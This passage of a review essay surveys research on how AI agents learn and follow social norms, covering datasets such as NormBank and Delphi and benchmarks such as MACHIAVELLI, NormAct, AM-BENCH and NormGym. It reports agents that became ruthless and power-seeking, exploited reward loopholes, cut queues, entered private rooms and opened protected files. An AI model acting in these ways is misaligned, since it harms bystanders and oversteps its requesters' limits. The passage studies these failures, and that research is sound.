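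A program can't always predict the effect of combining such conditions by considering each one separately. It is usually okay for a waiter to drink soda, and usually okay to drink soda while working, but not okay for a waiter to drink soda while working.

NormBank records no goals, so an assistant that uses it as a source of limits still has to work out which entries apply to its task. Its label "expected" also covers both what duty requires and what people are likely to do, so it mixes norms with common habits. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, avoid this mixing by storing how permissible a behaviour is separately from how common it is. Their program treats "You should not eat on the bus" as evidence of whether eating there is permissible and "People never eat on the bus" as evidence of how common it is. It can therefore represent cheating as both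 common and forbidden.

Their program can also represent ignorance. It uses Dempster–Shafer theory, which can give weight to a group of possible answers without dividing it among them. In one of Olson and Forbus's examples, a child on a first visit to a restaurant sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor, and nobody objects. Suppose the newcomer puts a weight of 0.6 on "obligatory or optional" and leaves 0.4 uncommitted. Support for "permissible" lies between 0.6 and 1. Support for "obligatory" lies anywhere between 0 and 1, because the newcomer has learned nothing about whether customers *have* to throw shells on the floor.

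People also disagree about the recorded norms. When Ziems and colleagues asked reviewers to check a sample of NormBank's human-written entries, a majority considered only 55 per cent fully correct. Some of the disagreement came from differences in background. For instance, one person knew that Cambodians honour their ancestors at New Year and another didn't. The conditions that GPT-3, an early large language model, proposed did slightly better, at 61 per cent, but tended to be more conventional. All of NormBank's writers lived in the United States, as did nearly all of those who wrote *Moral Stories*.

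### Delphi and its critics

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI combined Social Chemistry 101, Moral Stories and several other collections to train Delphi, a model that outputs a moral judgment of any act a user describes. They put it online in 2021, and users soon got offensive or absurd judgments from it.

Some critics objected to the idea of a universal oracle that must choose a verdict on whatever people type. Ziems and colleagues add that such models assume the most typical circumstances and can't revise a judgment when the circumstances change. Delphi labelled it inappropriate to yell and clench your fists, which is normal on a roller coaster; to breathe heavily, which is normal on a running track; and to ask people about their sex lives, which is normal in a doctor's surgery.

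Liwei Jiang and Delphi's other builders replied that Delphi was a research prototype, meant to describe people's judgments, not to give advice. Some of them later helped build a system that asks a clarifying question before it judges. In the version of their study that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025, they describe Delphi as a system trained to predict the moral judgments of people in the United States. They report that it handles new cases better than off-the-shelf language models, but concede that it has limited cultural awareness and is prone to bias. They also recommend combining learned judgments with explicit moral principles.

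This narrower aim answers the charge that Delphi is presented as a moral authority, and an assistant only needs such a model to predict judgments. The objection about circumstances is more serious for an assistant. "Taking a cup from the counter" is fine for the customer who ordered it and theft for most other people. A robot in the café can often find out whose cup it is, but it has to include that fact in its query to the model, so it must already treat ownership as relevant.

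### An artificial conscience in text games

A judgment affects what an agent does only if something connects it to the agent's choices. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues built such a connection in 2021 for Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games in which players type commands and earn points for progress. The researchers labelled harmful and helpful acts throughout the games. They then used a language model trained on people's moral judgments as an artificial conscience, which checked the commands an agent was considering. If it judged a command immoral, the agent's estimate of the command's value fell by a fixed amount:

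Q′ = Q − k

where Q is the number of future points the agent expected from the command and k is the deduction. This resembles the loss that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed for acts people would judge wrongful. The agents behaved less immorally and progressed about as far in the games as before. However, agents at that time got only a short way into most of the games, so they had little opportunity to discover what good behaviour might cost them.

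There was more of a trade-off between scoring points and behaving well in MACHIAVELLI, a larger test that Alexander Pan and colleagues released in 2023. It contains 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with more than half a million scenes. The researchers used language models to label the scenes for harms such as deception and for attempts to gain power. Agents trained only to score points tended to become ruthless. The researchers could make them less harmful, which usually lowered their scores, though some agents both scored higher and behaved better. In later work on the same games, classifiers predict whether a choice involves something like killing and adjust a trained agent's decisions as it plays. The designer can choose how much weight to give good behaviour relative to points.

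A large enough reward can outweigh the penalty that these systems attach to a bad act, just as it can outweigh the coffee robot's penalties. An agent that searches hard for points will also tend to find bad acts that the conscience misclassifies as acceptable.

### Predicting what other people find appropriate

Today's language models are trained on far more writing about human behaviour than any of these collections contains, and some predict judgments very well. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to produce 555 cases, such as laughing at a job interview or singing in a lift. They had ratings from 555 people in the United States, who had each judged 50 cases from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). They asked four models to estimate the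 average rating for each case, and compared the models' errors with how far each person's ratings were from the average.

| Model | Average error in points | Share of people with a larger error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100 per cent |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5 per cent |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1 per cent |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0 per cent |

People could give only whole numbers, while the models could use decimals. Rounding the models' answers made little difference, and each model still beat at least 96 per cent of the participants.

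The comparison also favours the models in another way, as Strimling and colleagues partly acknowledge. The models had to predict the average rating, whereas people gave their own opinions. Suppose half the participants rate an act 3 and the other half rate it 7. The average is 5, so a model that answers 5 has no error, while every participant is off by 2. The model does better than every participant, even if they all knew how divided the group was. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a rating of appropriateness is largely a person's estimate of a shared standard. They suggest that future studies ask people to predict the average too.

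An average can also hide the strong objections that an assistant most needs to know about. If half of a café's customers rate an act 0 and half rate it 9, the average is 4.5, the same as for an act that everyone finds middling, even though the first act will outrage half the customers.

All four models overestimated how appropriate people find kissing at the movies and underestimated how appropriate they find mumbling there. Strimling and colleagues suggest that films and novels make kissing in cinemas look more acceptable than it is to the people sitting nearby, and that the models missed that mumbling is the considerate way to talk during a film. Three of the four also rated reading in church too low. People gave it about 6.4, probably because they thought of hymns and prayers, while GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7. When one model overestimated a case, the others tended to as well, so an assistant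 can't rely on a second model to catch the first one's errors.

Even with these errors, the results are strong evidence that written language contains much information about everyday norms. They are weaker evidence that a model will apply those norms while carrying out a task. The cases describe how people behave in various places but not what they are trying to achieve, and a model can rate queue-jumping correctly when asked yet fail to take the queue into account when ordering coffee.

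### Conduct as the completion of a pattern

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that a program that learned to continue human writing might behave appropriately because people work in much the same way. In their theory, a person has something like a language model in the brain, which takes in what has happened so far and produces a likely continuation. They call this predictive pattern completion. For example, someone who walks into a café and sees a line goes to the back of it because that is how the pattern continues, usually without weighing the benefits and drawbacks of pushing in.

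Leibo and colleagues call a behaviour normative if people conventionally encourage it, or discourage the alternative, across a large group that includes strangers. They argue that a society holds together because it has ways of preventing and settling conflicts between people who want different things, including a shared sense of what is appropriate. They don't assume that its members share the same underlying goals.

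Leibo and colleagues' main example is an old AI safety puzzle about a cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. Researchers once expected this to be hard because they assumed that a designer would have to write a reward covering every such distinction. A language model has already learned that a phone is more likely to belong to somebody. Leibo and colleagues say that the designer can simply tell it to behave as a human janitor would. They expect such a system to fail by departing from its assigned role, as when a user tricks it into dropping its usual restrictions, rather than by ignoring side effects.

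That expectation was reasonable for models that had mainly learned to imitate people. Developers now also train models extensively by rewarding them for completing tasks, which can teach them to do things that no human janitor does, such as exploiting the loopholes that Liu, Mou and colleagues' model found. Such a model may still get the limits from pattern completion, but rewarding it for completing tasks also encourages it to find ways around them.

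A further objection is that a learned pattern may not fit the place where the assistant is working. Leibo and colleagues' own theory explains why. Some conventions hold among strangers throughout a society, while others exist only within a family or group of friends and depend on their shared history, such as whose turn it is to pay for dinner. People also follow some norms they can't state precisely, such as how close to stand to somebody in conversation. General writing describes the widespread conventions best. For example, if regulars at a café keep their place in line by leaving a bag on a stool, an assistant that completes the usual pattern will hand the bag in as lost property.

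New situations pose a different difficulty because they may resemble several familiar cases equally well. An assistant that orders from a dozen cafés and cancels eleven of the orders resembles a customer who changes his mind, which people usually forgive. It also resembles a prankster who sends pizzas to a stranger's house. People have recorded many judgments about both, but these don't settle which one the assistant resembles more.

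## Do AI agents act on norms they already know?

Language models can predict how appropriate people would find singing in a lift, but a robot sent to a counter has to notice the line of people on the way and change its route because of them. If models reliably acted on the norms they know, developers would only need to give them better records of people's judgments. Otherwise, the robot could still push in front of people even if its records were perfect.

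The most useful evidence comes from tasks that an agent can complete with or without breaking a norm. For example, a robot that cuts into a short line when it has plenty of time didn't need to cut to finish its errand.

### Eleven errands with an acceptable route

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) contains 550 such tasks in a simulator, with 50 versions of each of eleven errands. In one errand, the agent has to collect a toy bear from a pickup point where people are standing in line. In others, it has to cross a road, find a drink at a friend's house, or ask for directions near people who are already talking. The agent receives a first-person view of the scene and a map with numbered objects, and responds with a list of actions, such as walking to an object, speaking to someone or waiting. The researchers confirmed that every scene has at least one list of actions that reaches the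 goal without breaking the norm.

They scored the goal and the norm separately, and also reported joint success, which counts a trial as successful only if the agent reaches the goal without breaking any norm. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each attempted every scene with three versions of the request. The first named only the goal, the second added a broad reminder such as "Please follow traffic rules", and the third stated the specific rule, such as to use the crosswalk.

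Without a hint, the agents reached the goal in 67.4 per cent of trials and followed the norm in 24.7 per cent. They did both in 20.3 per cent. In 779 of the 1,650 trials, they reached the goal but broke the norm.

| Errand | Norm kept, no hint (%) | Norm kept, broad reminder (%) | Norm kept, rule stated (%) | Joint success, rule stated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 24.7 | 43.9 | 63.8 | 50.6 |
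| Wait in a queue | 9.3 | 35.3 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| Leave others' belongings alone | 56.0 | 93.3 | 100.0 | 59.3 |
| Give way to someone | 38.0 | 90.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Avoid interrupting a conversation | 68.7 | 74.0 | 92.7 | 42.7 |
| Stay out of private rooms | 0.7 | 16.7 | 71.3 | 47.3 |
| Wash a used dish | 0.0 | 0.0 | 42.7 | 36.7 |

A reminder such as "Please follow traffic rules" (middle column) doesn't tell an agent what the rules are, so an agent that improves after reading it must already have known the relevant rule. Across all eleven errands, such reminders raised norm-keeping by 19 percentage points, so the agents knew at least some norms that they hadn't acted on.

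Queuing is different because the agents complied in only about a third of trials even when the request said not to cut in line. To pass, an agent had to go to the end of the line, or wait there, before collecting the bear. The agents surely understood the instruction, but some of them may have been unable to work out from the picture where the line ended, which a hint can't fix.

Hints also led some agents to keep a norm but fail the errand. Telling them not to interrupt conversations raised how often they kept that norm from 68.7 to 92.7 per cent, but how often they both kept it and got directions fell from 56.0 to 42.7 per cent.

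Some of the norms are debatable. In the dish errand, an agent that eats some bread has to wash the bowl before it finishes, though plenty of people would leave the bowl until later. In the private-room errand, the agent is a guest whose friend asks for help finding a ball, which is in a bedroom with an open door. The agent fails if it walks in, although some hosts would think the request gave permission to enter. Zhao and colleagues report no scores for people on the same scenes, so it's unclear how many of these failures people would share. But few people would defend cutting in line for a toy bear, and the agents did worse on that errand than on most others.

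### Rules from a database and facts from the scene

To see what might help an agent that knows a norm but doesn't use it, Zhao and colleagues compared several kinds of hint. They used Gemini 3 Pro, which had reached the goal most often without hints. For one kind, a search program picked the five NormBank entries that best matched the task, the visible objects and the place. For another, a person described the relevant part of the scene without stating a rule, as in "Several people are already standing in an ordered line". A third came from NormPredictor, a small model the researchers had trained to look at a picture and write down the norm that applied.

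| Hint given to Gemini 3 Pro | Goal reached (%) | Norm kept (%) | Joint success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 21.6 | 19.5 |
| Five norms from NormBank | 83.6 | 24.5 | 23.1 |
| Broad reminder | 78.9 | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| NormPredictor's text | 74.2 | 50.2 | 46.0 |
| Description of the scene | 67.5 | 67.1 | 50.2 |
| Rule stated | 74.9 | 70.4 | 59.6 |

The retrieved norms made little difference, while the description helped almost as much as stating the rule. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is identifying the relevant evidence in a scene, and that access to general norms matters less. If so, a larger collection of recorded judgments would not help these agents much.

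Nobody checked whether the five retrieved norms were relevant, and a norm about when passengers may smoke in a limousine would not help a robot in a parcel queue. Stating the correct norm outright helped more than anything else, so retrieval may have done poorly only because the search program found the wrong norms.

The descriptions sometimes come close to stating the rule. The one for the private-room errand includes an instruction to consider whether to enter. Even the plain sentence about the line is a hint, because on Grice's account speakers don't give more information than they need to, so a requester who mentions a line presumably thinks it matters. A fairer test would mention the line among other true facts about the scene, such as the colour of the door and the number of windows.

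NormPredictor also had the advantage of training on 100 pictures of each of the eleven errands used in the test. Even so, it identified the right norm in only 34 per cent of the queue scenes, compared with 67.3 per cent overall.

### What agents do when a requirement is missing

In Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's phone tasks, the best model met every unstated requirement 48.3 per cent of the time. These tasks can also go right or wrong without the user noticing at first. For example, an assistant asked to delete old documents to free up space can delete the largest ones immediately, or first check which have backups.

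The researchers kept only tasks that at least one leading model failed. They also had one model write each scenario and another attempt it. Whenever the second model succeeded, the first made the scenario harder, until the second failed or the process reached a set limit.

Discarding the easy cases can lower a score a lot. Suppose five models each fail a different 20 out of 1,000 everyday tasks, and a benchmark keeps only the 100 tasks that one of them failed. Each model scores 80 per cent on the benchmark, although it succeeds at 98 per cent of the original tasks. Making the remaining tasks harder lowers the scores further.

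The models failed to look for relevant information, and they changed settings without checking whether the change should be temporary. Giving them more time to reason raised the pass rates of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 by only about 1.5 percentage points, and the other models did no better or slightly worse. This makes sense if the problem is a failure to look, since an assistant that never opens the calendar can't discover what is in it by thinking longer.

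The test didn't let the models ask the user anything. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded how often agents ask when they can. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or setting permissions for a folder. One version specified the goal, the context and the constraints, while each of the others made one of these vague or left it out. The researchers ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in each of four harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools.

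With everything specified, the agents completed 77.0 per cent of runs and respected the constraints in 98.7 per cent.

| What the request lacked | Task completed (%) | Constraints respected (%) | Both (%) | Agent asked a question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 |
| Constraints vague | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 |
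| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 |

Agents seldom ask about missing constraints because they can carry on without them, whereas a missing goal leaves them stuck and gives them a reason to ask. To estimate what would happen if somebody answered every question, Huang and colleagues replaced the scores of runs that contained a question with scores from the fully specified version of the task. When constraints were missing, this raised the share of runs that respected them only from 4.7 to 9.4 per cent, because so few runs contained a question. How often agents asked also depended on the harness: they asked in 26.6 per cent of underspecified runs in NullClaw, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 per cent in the other three. A developer may therefore be able to make an assistant ask more often by changing the harness, without retraining the model.

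The 4.7 per cent figure overstates the agents' disregard for unstated limits. In the full version of the meeting task, the request forbids the agent to open protected profiles, and the tool's description says the profile is private and not needed. The version with missing constraints removes both warnings and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that then opened the profile was following an instruction and had little reason to ask first. The vague version is a better test of whether agents ask, because it warns against secret material but presents the protected files as part of the normal procedure. A careful employee might well check with someone first, and the agents asked in 5.8 per cent of such runs.

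### An old worry about literal-minded machines

These results bear on a long-running dispute about what makes powerful AI dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) imagines a machine that grants wishes exactly as specified. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be farther from its centre, but doesn't specify that she should be unhurt. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a similar example from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room.

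Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that language models had made part of this worry look exaggerated. GPT-4 generally did what people meant and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. He thought it mattered that the model gave these answers openly, since a machine might understand human values and still lie about them or keep silent. He argued that designers could soon ask a model whether an outcome was good and use its answer as the measure of value that earlier researchers had expected to be hard to specify. He did not claim that this would make a machine care about the measure.

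Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger responded to this kind of argument by saying they had never expected a capable machine to misunderstand people. Barnett quotes Soares recalling that people argued a machine could learn about values by reading and watching, but "the hard bit is in making it care". The institute's 2017 research agenda makes the same point by noting that people know natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway. Bensinger also answered Barnett's historical examples in detail.

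The same agenda says it is implausible to write out people's intentions in a machine-readable form, even for simple tasks. That supports Barnett's claim that the institute considered both specification and motivation difficult. His critics can still object that a measure good enough for answering questions might fail when a powerful system searches for ways to score well on it. The agents in text games could exploit a similar flaw when their artificial conscience misjudged a harmful act as acceptable.

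A year later, Barnett restated his main point in terms of behaviour, writing that models usually carry out instructions as the user intended and don't pursue them to literal extremes. The queue scenes are a counterexample to a strong version of this claim, because nearly anyone who asks for a parcel means the agent to wait its turn, and the agents did so in only 9.3 per cent of trials. They didn't take the request to an extreme, though, since they fetched the parcel by a convenient route and stopped. An assistant can therefore interpret a request sensibly and still overlook the other people affected by how it carries the request out.

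These trials also don't prove that models know the norms but don't care about them. Without a hint, Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal while breaking the norm in 58 per cent of trials, and with a description of the scene it did so in 17 per cent. If it had already noticed the queue and didn't mind cutting in, a description of the queue should have changed little. However, obeying a stated rule is weak evidence of concern for the people in the queue, because an agent that cared only about pleasing its requester would obey too.

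### Not noticing and not caring

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible explanations for a similar gap in theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. A model may lack the ability, have it but not use it unless asked, or represent the relevant facts internally without connecting them to its choice of action. In the queue example, the agent may not know the norm, may know it but not think of it while planning, or may register that it is about to cut in and do so anyway, for instance because it is indifferent to the norm. The effect of broad reminders is evidence against the first explanation for many of the norms in NormAct, and the effect of scene descriptions favours the second over the third.

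Zhao and colleagues tried to separate the causes of failure by having another model label each failed trial. The share of all trials in which an agent apparently failed to recognise the norm fell from 47.3 per cent without a hint to 12.5 per cent with the rule stated, while the share with a failure to balance the goal and the norm rose from 6.8 to 21.9 per cent. The second label also covers agents that kept the norm but missed the goal, so the rise doesn't show that agents chose the goal once they knew the rule. The labels are also rough. They matched those of a human reviewer, who could see the model's answers, in 97 of 120 cases.

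A model can have the right information and fail to act on it, as an experiment that didn't involve social norms shows. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a small model, gpt-oss-20b, navigate a grid where it had to collect a key to pass a locked door. The researchers could tell with complete accuracy from the model's internal activity, before it began to reason, whether it had the key and whether the door was open, even in situations they hadn't used to build their method. Yet the model's moves often fitted poorly with this information and the preferences they inferred from its behaviour. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

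Letting the model reason before it moved reduced the average mismatch from 0.467 to 0.268 on the researchers' scale, although its position was then harder to read precisely from its internal activity. Reasoning seems to have helped the model use what it knew more than it improved what it knew. In the phone tasks, by contrast, longer reasoning hardly helped, perhaps because the models hadn't gathered the information.

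Asking an agent afterwards whether it noticed the queue would not settle which explanation is right, because the question itself may draw its attention to the queue. Models are also poor at identifying where a run went wrong. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) had models review finished runs, some of which contained errors such as booking a hotel when the user had only asked for a comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80 out of 100 for telling safe runs from unsafe ones, but only 36 for finding the faulty steps and naming the exact type of error.

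A better test would vary how much an agent loses by following the norm. Researchers could put two people in line in some scenes and twenty in others, and penalize the agent for each minute it waits. An agent that notices the line but gives the norm little weight should queue behind two people and push past twenty. If the agent instead overlooks lines, it should, if anything, push past two people and queue behind twenty, because twenty are harder to miss.

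Researchers could also check, without mentioning the queue, whether the model's internal activity registers that it is about to cut in as it plans. They could then strengthen or weaken that signal and see whether the plan changes. *Agentic Large Language Models* proposes an experiment of this kind for theory of mind, using the cooperative card game Hanabi. If the signal is absent until someone mentions the queue, the agent hadn't noticed that it was cutting in. If the signal is present and the agent still cuts in, researchers would still have to find out whether it gives the norm little weight or fails to connect the norm to its plan.

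The intervention may be difficult in practice. When Okcu and colleagues replaced the model's written reasoning with reasoning from another decision, its action tended to match the new text. Editing its internal activity had much less effect, even where that activity clearly encoded the relevant facts. A failed edit would therefore not rule out that the queue affects the model's choice, because the researchers might have edited activity that doesn't influence that choice.

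## Can AI agents learn a community's norms on arrival?

A reminder can help an agent use a norm it already knows, but not one it has never come across. Some norms exist in only one shop. For example, customers at a bakery may queue along the wall so that the door can open, and probably nobody has written about it.

The four views imply different approaches to such rules. A record of people's judgments is little use if the rule is local, new or arbitrary. Knowing the requester's wishes perfectly doesn't help either, because the requester may want the robot to follow the bakery's custom but not know what that custom is. The law seldom covers the shape of a queue, though a sign or a member of staff might. Otherwise, the assistant has to work out the rule from what people do and how they react, as the view based on shared rules proposes. Researchers use the term "normative competence" for the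 ability to learn from interaction what a community permits and to act accordingly.

*Social Contract AI* (Fränken, Kwok and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to give an assistant this ability. GPT-4 learned from simulated players of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. After each set of games, the model rewrote a short policy for itself. When all the players were selfish, or all altruistic, the model's own offers closely matched theirs after one revision. But a model that had learned to be selfish with dollars became far more generous when the currency was grams of medicine, because it fell back towards the altruistic default the researchers had given it. It also learned more slowly when players made generous offers in rude language. Selfish players always offered nothing and altruistic ones everything,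 so the study shows that a model can copy a uniform practice but does not show whether it can tell a required practice from a common one.

### Errands under a hidden rule

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on rules that no model could have read about. A newcomer enters a simulated café, a grid seen from above with 6 to 10 agents in all. The newcomer has a two-part errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving by a particular door. One hidden norm, from a set of 50, applies to everyone in the café. Some norms restrict where agents may go or when they may move, and others assign seats by shirt colour. Sixteen of the 50 set the shape of the queue. Under one of these, the line runs two steps back from the counter, two steps to the right, and then straight back. A newcomer who lines up directly behind the others, as in an ordinary queue, breaks this rule without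 pushing ahead of anyone.

When an agent breaks the norm, the move still works, but a red cross appears beside the agent for one step. The newcomer earns 10 points for each part of the errand and loses 20 for each breach. It has 200 steps to run errands, watch the others and write down its best guess at the norm. At least one of the other agents doesn't know the norm either, so the newcomer can see penalties happen. The researchers then freeze the guess and set six new errands, three in the café and three in another place, such as a bank or a library. The shortest route always breaks the norm, so an agent that ignores norms can't pass by luck.

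| Agent | Joint success, all norms, café (%) | All norms, other places (%) | Queue norms, café (%) | Queue norms, other places (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 | 51.3 | 66.7 | 54.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 | 40.7 | 20.8 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 16.7 | 37.5 | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7 | 88.7 | 91.7 | 83.4 |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 100.0 |

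The errands were easy. Claude Opus 5 scored 95.7 per cent for completing them in the café, with half credit for completing half an errand, so most of its failures were breaches of the norm. GPT-5.6 Sol could also follow most of the norms once it knew them, so its main difficulty was finding out what they were. What the agents did learn carried over to new places fairly well, unlike what GPT-4 learned about dollars.

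In the café, GPT-5.6 Sol drops from second place to last on the queue norms, for reasons that are unclear from the results. It succeeded in 10 of 48 trials, but in 44 of 48 when it knew the shape of the line. In NormAct's parcel queue, by contrast, agents mostly cut in even when instructed not to in the request. NormGym gives agents everyone's position as text as well as in a picture, which may make a queue rule easier to follow once they know it.

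The human figures are higher than an average person's would be, because the researchers counted only the best result for each norm. Fifty people each tried two of 25 norms, so on average four people attempted each one. If each person had a 41 per cent chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 88 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues showed that people can solve the tasks, as they intended, but an average person might do worse than Claude Opus 5.

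The agents' instructions also mentioned that a norm might apply and asked them to work out what it was. A robot in a real bakery wouldn't get this help. NormGym therefore doesn't test for the problem that NormAct exposed, in which an agent doesn't think about norms at all.

### One's own penalties and other people's

After every step, the agent stated its current guess. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol score each guess against the real norm. Human raters checked 300 of these scores and agreed with about 70 per cent. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then stalled, although the agents kept breaking norms and receiving penalties. Guesses improved most after the agent itself was penalised, less after another agent was penalised, and hardly at all after other agents complied.

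In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must not move within six squares of an agent from another group. It kept this inference from step 40 to step 96, even though other agents made 173 such moves without penalty. It revised the inference only when one of its own moves brought a penalty.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's Bayesian learner, which updates the probability of each possible norm as it observes others' actions, would have assigned this norm a low probability much sooner. Even if a norm against such moves made each one only 5 per cent less likely, observing 173 of them would cut the odds that the norm exists by a factor of about 7,000. A learner that also used the penalties would need to observe only one such move, because NormGym penalises every breach and the move drew no penalty.

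The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had to generate the rule itself, while the Bayesian learner chose from a ready-made list. Even with that list, the Bayesian learner adopted many false norms. The two methods might work well together, with a language model proposing rules and an ordinary program tallying the evidence for and against each.

Such a program might help because part of the problem may be the memory that NormGym gives its agents. An agent's written record covers its last ten steps, including everyone's positions, plus up to five of its own earlier penalties. Another agent's penalty appears only as a red cross in the picture for that step, and the record omits it unless the agent mentioned it in its reasoning or its guess. A person looking at the same screen can remember the cross. Li and colleagues could test this explanation by giving agents a log of everybody's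 penalties. Limited memory doesn't fully explain the 173 moves, though. About three of them happened at every step, and the agent only had to notice that the current picture showed no crosses.

Some agents do learn from other agents' penalties because their designers built them to. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave each agent a public record of every sanction in its group. Each agent used the record to train a classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into approved and disapproved. The agents also had a built-in motive to punish whatever their group disapproved of. In two simulated problems where everyone gains from cooperation but each agent is tempted to leave the work to others, groups of these agents cooperated and earned more. However, they learned by trial and error, which takes far more experience than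 a newcomer gets in 200 steps.

Language models may also do better when they can reread the evidence. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) put models into simulated group chats with three or four other members who followed a hidden norm, such as answering bad news with a dark joke instead of sympathy. Nobody told the models that there was a norm, but they could reread the whole conversation. Claude Opus 4.7 backed down or corrected itself after 84.3 per cent of the reproaches it received, and Gemini 3.1 Pro after 79.7 per cent, while four open-weight models did so after 57.6 to 71.9 per cent. Models noticed direct complaints more reliably than mockery.

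Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro probably learned something by watching others follow the norm. The more often they had seen this before first breaking the norm themselves, the less they broke it afterwards. The correlations were modest, at −0.33 for Claude and −0.24 for Gemini, and the open-weight models showed none. An easy norm could produce the same correlation without any learning, because models would first break it late, after many demonstrations, and rarely break it again. But the open-weight models should then show the pattern too. The result seems to conflict with NormGym's finding that models learn almost nothing from seeing others comply.

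The models' existing habits also interfered, since an agent with a strong default has to overcome it as well as learn the local rule. All six models followed norms of informal address almost perfectly, but they followed norms of formal address only 64 per cent of the time on average.

### Training for normative competence

If models don't pick up norms well by themselves, developers might train them to. Li and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model. They trained it on 33 norms and tested it on 17 others of the same general kinds, on which it had no joint success before training. One version practised choosing permitted actions, and another practised judging whether another agent's move broke the norm. The best version combined the two and reached 13.7 per cent joint success.

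Training on judgment alone raised the model's accuracy at judging other agents' moves under unfamiliar norms from 53.4 to 79.9 per cent, but its joint success stayed at zero. After training, the models' guesses still barely changed when they saw others act or receive penalties. Each training exercise gave the model a ready-made history and one question about it, whereas a newcomer has to decide at each step what is worth remembering. A larger model might make better use of the same training, but the researchers didn't test this.

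Simpler programs trained only with rewards and penalties did poorly. Li and colleagues trained one from scratch on each norm for a million steps. Without penalties for breaches and collisions, the better version completed every errand in the café but had a joint success of only 6.7 per cent. With penalties, its joint success rose only to 8 per cent, and it completed far fewer errands. It spent more than half its steps waiting, and in about a fifth of the trials it only waited.

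### Copying the habits along with the rule

A newcomer also has to work out which of the things people do are required. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reading the Room*, using a debating group in which two established agents and a newcomer discuss difficult exam questions. The newcomer gains a lot from reading the others' reasoning, but they share it only if the newcomer's message obeys a hidden rule, such as including a light-bulb emoji, staying under 30 words or writing the made-up word "drendal" instead of "and". Otherwise they reply "No response." The newcomer mostly watches at first and gradually joins in more over 50 questions.

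A newcomer with only a memory of its last ten debates rarely followed the rule, even when it was a version of Claude Sonnet. Wynn and colleagues conclude that agents need a separate component for learning norms, which they call a normative module. That may be too strong, because the memory-only newcomer's instructions didn't mention hidden rules. They only urged it to re-establish dialogue if others wouldn't engage, while the instructions for three of the four modules referred to a norm or criterion to identify. Some of the difference may therefore come from knowing there is a rule to look for.

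The researchers tried four modules, each of which edits the newcomer's message before it goes out:

- Direct Edit rewrites the message to resemble past messages from the established agents, without stating a rule.
- Infer + Edit writes down what the rule seems to be and then applies it.
- Contrastive compares the established agents' messages with those that got the newcomer shut out.
- Theory of Mind estimates what each established agent believes the rule to be.

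Direct Edit did best, following the rule 61 per cent of the time on average. Infer + Edit's results depended heavily on the model it used, averaging 6 per cent with Qwen3 8B and 63 per cent with Gemma 4 31B. The modules handled rules about inserting a symbol or phrase about twice as well as rules about the whole message, such as its length.

Wynn and colleagues then gave individual established agents harmless habits, such as using a star symbol or the word "side". Nobody enforced these habits, but the newcomer copied them, and the modules that followed the real rule best also tended to copy the most habits. In one case, the real rule was to include a lightning bolt, but the module's description of the rule also listed the star, "side" and the made-up word "velmish".

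Psychologists call the copying of needless actions over-imitation. Young children do it too, often because they take the actions to be norms, but they copy less when copying has a downside for them. To test whether the modules would also copy less, the researchers limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the established agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. With Gemma 4 31B, both accuracy and rule-following fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues infer that the modules kept copying and reached the word limit. This is plausible, but the lower scores are only indirect evidence of what the messages contained.

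Copying everything is reasonable when it takes little effort. A newcomer that includes the lightning bolt, the star and "velmish" gets an answer but can't tell from it which of the three mattered. A refusal is no more informative if the message lacked all three. To find out, the newcomer would have to leave out one item at a time and see whether other agents still replied, or notice that an established agent without the star was never shut out. None of the modules ran such experiments deliberately.

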